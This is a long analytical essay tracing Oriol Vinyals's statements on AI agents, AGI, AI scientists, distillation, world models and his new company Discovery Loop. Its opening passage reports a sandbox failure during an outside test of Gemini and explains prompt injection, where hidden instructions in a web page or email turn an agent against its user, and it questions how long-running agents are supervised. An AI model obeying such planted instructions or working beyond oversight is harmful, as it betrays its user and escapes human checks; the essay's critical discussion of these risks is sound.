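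In Gemini's case, the sandbox failed before the model did anything wrong. Someone familiar with the matter told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that such tests typically use the internet. The difficulty with Vinyals's advice is that a sandbox is safest when it is cut off from the outside world, but most of what he wanted from a digital body requires a connection. Once an agent is online, its developers also have to rely on its judgment about where to stop.

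None of the fifteen chapters Google DeepMind lists for the episode is about safety. Before the demonstrations, Fry and Vinyals did not discuss prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to make an agent work for them instead of its user. Google knew of this danger, and Hassabis writes that it was training Mariner to put the user's instructions first.

They also left open who would watch an agent during a long task. Pichai promised agents that would act "with your supervision", which is easy to picture when a user clicks to approve a purchase, but harder when a model works alone for weeks and then sends an email. And they did not ask whether a model should tailor the news to a user's politics, although the model in Vinyals's own example did.

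### AGI from a distance and up close

Vinyals thought that how near AGI seemed depended on how familiar one was with the models. If someone had shown him the models of 2024 five or ten years earlier and told him they came from a secret laboratory, he would have said they came from a future in which AGI had arrived or was very close. People who use the models every day notice their faults, such as inventing facts. "The closer you are, the more you find," he said, though overall he felt that AGI was "getting pretty close".

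This could mean that people keep raising the standard as machines meet it. It could also mean that a short trial makes a model look better than it is, because it shows how many subjects the model can handle but little about how often it fails. A later test supports the second explanation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that led its index of AI capabilities.

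Vinyals expected superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, to appear first in particular fields, and he told Fry that narrow examples already existed. AlphaFold predicted protein shapes better than any person could, but did nothing else. The Decoder reports that he expected early breakthroughs mainly in sciences where success is clearly defined. He said that even a general model might need "some specialization" to reach superintelligence in a field, and that specializing had been worthwhile for protein folding. He had defended AlphaFold's purpose-built components in much the same way in 2022.

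The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, soon tested this view. In 2024 Google DeepMind had entered AlphaProof, which wrote proofs in a formal language that software can check line by line. Together with a second system for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard. For 2025 the company dropped AlphaProof and used a version of Gemini that worked in ordinary language. Gemini solved five of the six problems and reached gold-medal standard.

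Tay led the effort with three others. Latent Space summarises the reasoning behind the change as "If one model can't do it, can we get to AGI?" Many colleagues had not shared this confidence in a single general model trained by reinforcement learning.

The result fits the first half of Vinyals's prediction, since mathematics has unusually clear standards of success. It counts against the second half, because the general model did better than the specialised system it replaced. The model was still somewhat specialised, because the team spent about a week training a version of Gemini for the contest. That is far less work than building a separate system. A gold medal is also still a human standard that dozens of teenagers reach every year.

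## 2025 and 2026: what Vinyals said as the models improved

In December 2024 Vinyals imagined an agent that would teach itself StarCraft. In a speech on 26 November 2025, he described one that tried to do scientific research. He was accepting an honorary doctorate from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia (UPC) in Barcelona, where he had studied mathematics and telecommunications engineering. The speech appears in UPC's *Oriol Vinyals, doctor honoris causa* (2025).

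### The builder's dilemma

Vinyals defined an AI scientist as a system that can form hypotheses, run experiments and draw conclusions by itself. The people who build such systems face what he called the builder's dilemma, the question of whether they are "designing our own obsolescence".

His main example was an internal Google DeepMind agent that his team had asked to rediscover AlphaFold in hours instead of years, with no outside help. The agent did background research, drafted a plan and revised it after reading papers. It installed software, downloaded datasets, invented and named a network design, and started writing code and fixing its own errors. It had not recreated AlphaFold, but Vinyals thought the only question left was when an AI would.

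The test is easier than it sounds because AlphaFold's developers published their methods, so an agent allowed to read papers can find much of the answer there. Vinyals also said an agent had read a paper, thought of an improvement and shown by experiment that it worked. That would be better evidence of original research, but he did not name the paper or say how large the improvement was.

He had told Fry that even a general model might need some specialization to reach superintelligence in a field. He didn't repeat this qualification in Barcelona, where he called AlphaFold a specialist and presented Gemini's gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad as the leap to a generalist. He said the same system won gold at a university programming contest a few weeks later and was the one visitors used on Gemini's website. His account omits the week that Tay's team had spent preparing Gemini for the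 Olympiad.

Vinyals answered the dilemma with a confident no. A professor at Berkeley had once told him that 90% of a doctorate is asking the right question, and Vinyals expected people to keep asking the questions while agents ran the experiments. But his definition of an AI scientist includes forming hypotheses, and he said systems were close to producing "genuinely creative" ones. That leaves people to decide which problems matter, and doing so may take far fewer scientists. Vinyals instead expected AI to make science accessible enough for everyone in his audience to take part.

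He also wanted to give AI scientists full access to computers, data centres and the internet. Although he had told Fry that developers must be careful about what an agent can access, in Barcelona he said little about risk beyond noting "critical challenges and uncertainty". Eduard Alarcón, the professor who introduced him, named him among the prominent figures calling for red lines against unacceptable risks, but Vinyals did not say where he would draw them.

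### Assistants, education and harm

A month later he talked about more ordinary uses of AI with the Catalan newspaper Ara, which published the interview on 27 December 2025 as *Oriol Vinyals: "I use an AI personal assistant"*. His assistant could read the documents his large team shared. It pointed out discussions that deserved his attention and suggested whom to talk to about an idea. It also summarised new papers and proposed research. The assistant was much like the news reader he had described to Fry, but applied to his own job.

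Vinyals thought AI tutors would matter most in places without a university nearby. He accepted that students who learn a subject only from AI cannot catch its mistakes, and he praised an exam in which a professor hands out two AI-generated solutions and asks students to find the errors. He also predicted, without giving an argument, that in future AI "won't make mistakes". This is much bolder than his remark to Fry that people find more faults the closer they get to the models.

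The interviewer raised the cases of people who had married a chatbot, or killed themselves after one advised them to. Vinyals replied that a minority will always fall into extremes and that the most common uses are positive. His answer doesn't address whether developers could have prevented the deaths, and even a tiny minority of a huge number of users can be many people. He was more cautious at home, where he kept his three-year-old daughter away from screens because he wanted to understand their effects first. He still had Gemini write a version of the AlphaFold story to read at her nursery.

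He said little about regulation, beyond saying that Google tests its tools before release. On copyright, he compared models to artists who study earlier artists and then add something of their own. The comparison is weaker for the step before learning, when a company copies the works into its training data.

He said the same computation took 30 times less power on Google's sixth generation of chips than on its second. Total power use still rises if the amount of computation grows more than 30-fold, and he said demand was growing exponentially.

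### Small models that overtake large ones

Vinyals returned to training methods in May 2026, in the conversation among Gemini's leaders marking the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash at I/O, Google's developer conference. The Transcript Desk sometimes mixes up the speakers, so it isn't always certain who said what. For example, it attributes a joke about having twins to Vinyals in the opening clip and to Shazeer later.

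Vinyals said he was pleasantly surprised that each new Flash model, the smaller and cheaper kind, kept matching or beating the previous generation's larger Pro model. He could explain the first case, because the original recipe left a lot of room for improvement, but the trend had continued and even sped up. The method was distillation, which he had helped develop in work that used 50 specialist networks and 300 million images. He said it had since become simpler, with one excellent teacher model and one student model.

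In a language model, the teacher gives a probability for every token that could come next. Distillation adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference between the two models' probabilities, usually measured as:

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the teacher gives to token i, and qᵢ is the student's. The sum is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

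A confident teacher causes a problem, because it puts nearly all the probability on one option and the student learns little about the others. Vinyals mentioned that his team used to use tricks with "softmax temperatures" to deal with this. The temperature is a number T by which the software divides the teacher's raw scores, zᵢ, before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

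Suppose a teacher model scores a picture 10 for "sports car", 6 for "taxi" and 0 for "wolf". At a temperature of T = 1, the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.004%. At T = 4, they are 69%, 25% and 6%, which makes the resemblance between the car and the taxi much easier to learn. Dean jokingly stopped Vinyals before he could say more about the current recipe.

This is consistent with what Vinyals had told Fry about diminishing returns, because he expected better methods to add to the gains from size, and distillation is one of those methods. Kavukcuoglu said that current models were not much bigger than those of three or four years earlier, although they could do far more. But a company still has to train a strong model to act as the teacher before it can distil a small one.

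Shazeer was disappointed that models still needed so much data. He estimated that people learn about a thousand times as efficiently, since a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime and models train on trillions. Kavukcuoglu objected that evolution had already "pre-trained" people. Shazeer answered that the "source code" was quite small, presumably meaning that the human genome can hold little inherited knowledge. If he is right, models with better algorithms could learn far more from existing text, as Vinyals had hoped in 2024.

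### Evaluation and the 30-day run

Vinyals said evaluation had been surprisingly difficult. If test questions leak into the training data, a model may remember the answers. Even without leaks, a score is of little use if users do not agree that the model has improved. The shortage of reliable judgments he had described to Fry therefore affects testing as well as training.

The host, Logan Kilpatrick, wondered whether Google might announce at I/O 2027 that a model had been working by itself for 30 days. Vinyals thought this would take improvements at every level. The model would need memory systems and continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. It would also need better hardware, because such a run would use "a zillion tokens".

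Dean said he would prefer the job to take one day. Shazeer pointed out that agents rely on tools built for people and might spend 29 and a half of the 30 days waiting for them. In that case, even an infinitely fast model would save only half a day. Tools that ran ten times faster would cut the job to about three and a half days.

### World models

The day after I/O, Vinyals gave a longer interview to Jacob Effron for the podcast Unsupervised Learning. They started with Gemini Omni, which can generate and edit video and which Google presents as a world model. Vinyals gave this term two meanings, according to Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview. In the older sense, a world model compresses video into concepts, such as objects and their movements, and discards irrelevant detail. Omni is more like a renderer, generating a movement or change that a user describes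 in words. A robot or self-driving car could use such a model to predict the result of an action before taking it.

Vinyals thought images and video had not yet had their "GPT moment", in which a model would learn from pictures alone and understand the world about as well as language models do from text. His example was deriving the law of gravity from video. His position had hardly changed since he and Fry discussed the movements of the planets, and he still had no result to report. He was also unsure whether this breakthrough was necessary. But he now saw knowledge from one kind of data helping with another, a benefit his team had not quite found with Gato in 2022.

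It would even be hard to recognise success, because a model also trained on text can explain gravity using explanations from that text. Vinyals suggested training a video model separately, then aligning its internal concepts with those of a language model, much as researchers have aligned two languages without using translated sentences. Researchers could then use the language model to describe what the video model had learned. However, the language model's training text also covers gravity, so they would still have to show that the explanation came from the video.

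The main obstacle for robots was precision. Picking up an object requires feeling it in the hand and using exactly the right amount of force, and Vinyals said there was no data for touch. He expected world models to help robots with planning sooner than with fine movements.

### Memory in files and practice without enough tasks

According to the episode summary in *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, Vinyals preferred to store what an agent learns in files outside the network rather than by changing its weights, because files are more practical when a company serves many users. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so separate copies for a million users would take up 140 million gigabytes. A megabyte of notes for each user would take up only 1,000 gigabytes in total. Developers could reduce the space needed for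 weights by training a small extra set for each user, but people can also read and correct files.

This refines the account of memory he gave Fry, which did not include an agent's own experience. Kavukcuoglu had said at I/O that versions of this kind of memory existed but were not yet good enough for everyone to want to turn them on.

Vinyals also thought reinforcement learning for language models was short of data, which had never been a problem for game-playing programs. AlphaStar could play as many matches as DeepMind's computers could run, but a language model needs varied tasks with reliable scores. He was more hopeful than in 2024, though, because training on narrow subjects such as mathematics and code had improved other abilities surprisingly well. If that continues, developers won't need an exact score for every kind of work.

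According to Z Finance's summary, Vinyals cared more about building a model that could learn new rules and improve from experience than one that excelled at mathematics or programming. He also expected models to write their own scaffolding, the software around a model that divides a job among tools and helper agents, though people still wrote most of it. In 2024 he had similarly argued that models should devise their own thinking steps for each request.

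Vinyals had told Fry that AGI was "getting pretty close", and he now thought it might already be here in some meaningful sense. He again argued that many people would have called the current models AGI if they had seen them years earlier, and said that the standard keeps rising. But he still thought the models lacked the crucial ability to keep learning from real experience, so whether AGI had arrived depended on whether the definition included that ability.

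### Discovery Loop

Vinyals told Effron that he was working on models that could reprogram and improve themselves. In August 2026 he left Google to co-found Discovery Loop with Dean, Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, an engineer who helped build Google's early infrastructure. Dean became chief executive. The four had worked together for 14 to 30 years, according to Jacobs and Dean in *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*.

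In his farewell post on X, Vinyals wrote that emails with Dean had brought him to Google 13 years earlier, and that Dean was now challenging him to take the next step. iSabadell's *El sabadellenc Oriol Vinyals deixa l'IA de Google per cofundar una empresa* (2026) quotes the post and reports that Google would be a founding investor and technology partner in the company he was leaving to co-found. The article also includes his TED talk, *The dilemma of AI-driven science*, whose title recalls the Barcelona speech. Stanciuc's *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (2026) reports that Vinyals joined 224 Ventures, a fund for young AI companies, that same month, along with the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

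Discovery Loop aims to automate the cycle in which researchers propose an experiment, run it, study the results and try again. Its agents would run thousands of experiments at once, first to improve the company's own machine-learning systems and later to work on problems such as developing better medicines and cheaper solar power. The founders believe this approach can work for any such cycle "with measurable outcomes".

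Vinyals had been stressing that condition since 2022. Machine learning meets it unusually well, because experiments run on a computer and often produce a number, such as a model's loss. Medicine is harder because a trial may take years to show whether a drug works, and faster agents cannot shorten the time patients take to respond.

The founders also imagine "a handful of people" doing research faster and better than today's massive teams. In Barcelona, Vinyals had said that AI scientists would not replace him. Both could be true if the amount of research grows enough, but each project would need far fewer researchers if the founders succeed.

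Dean announced on 2 December that the company had raised $1.2 billion. Dean (2026) confirms in *Our Seed Round* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was among the investors. The company did not disclose its valuation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, though Business Insider had reported talks in August at around $10 billion.

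Writing on behalf of all 43 staff, Dean said that agents had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on the company's models and infrastructure. He did not say how many of the loops led to an improvement. He also said the company's productivity per person was at least ten times what the team had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he did not name. He had begun sharing early results with a small group of companies.
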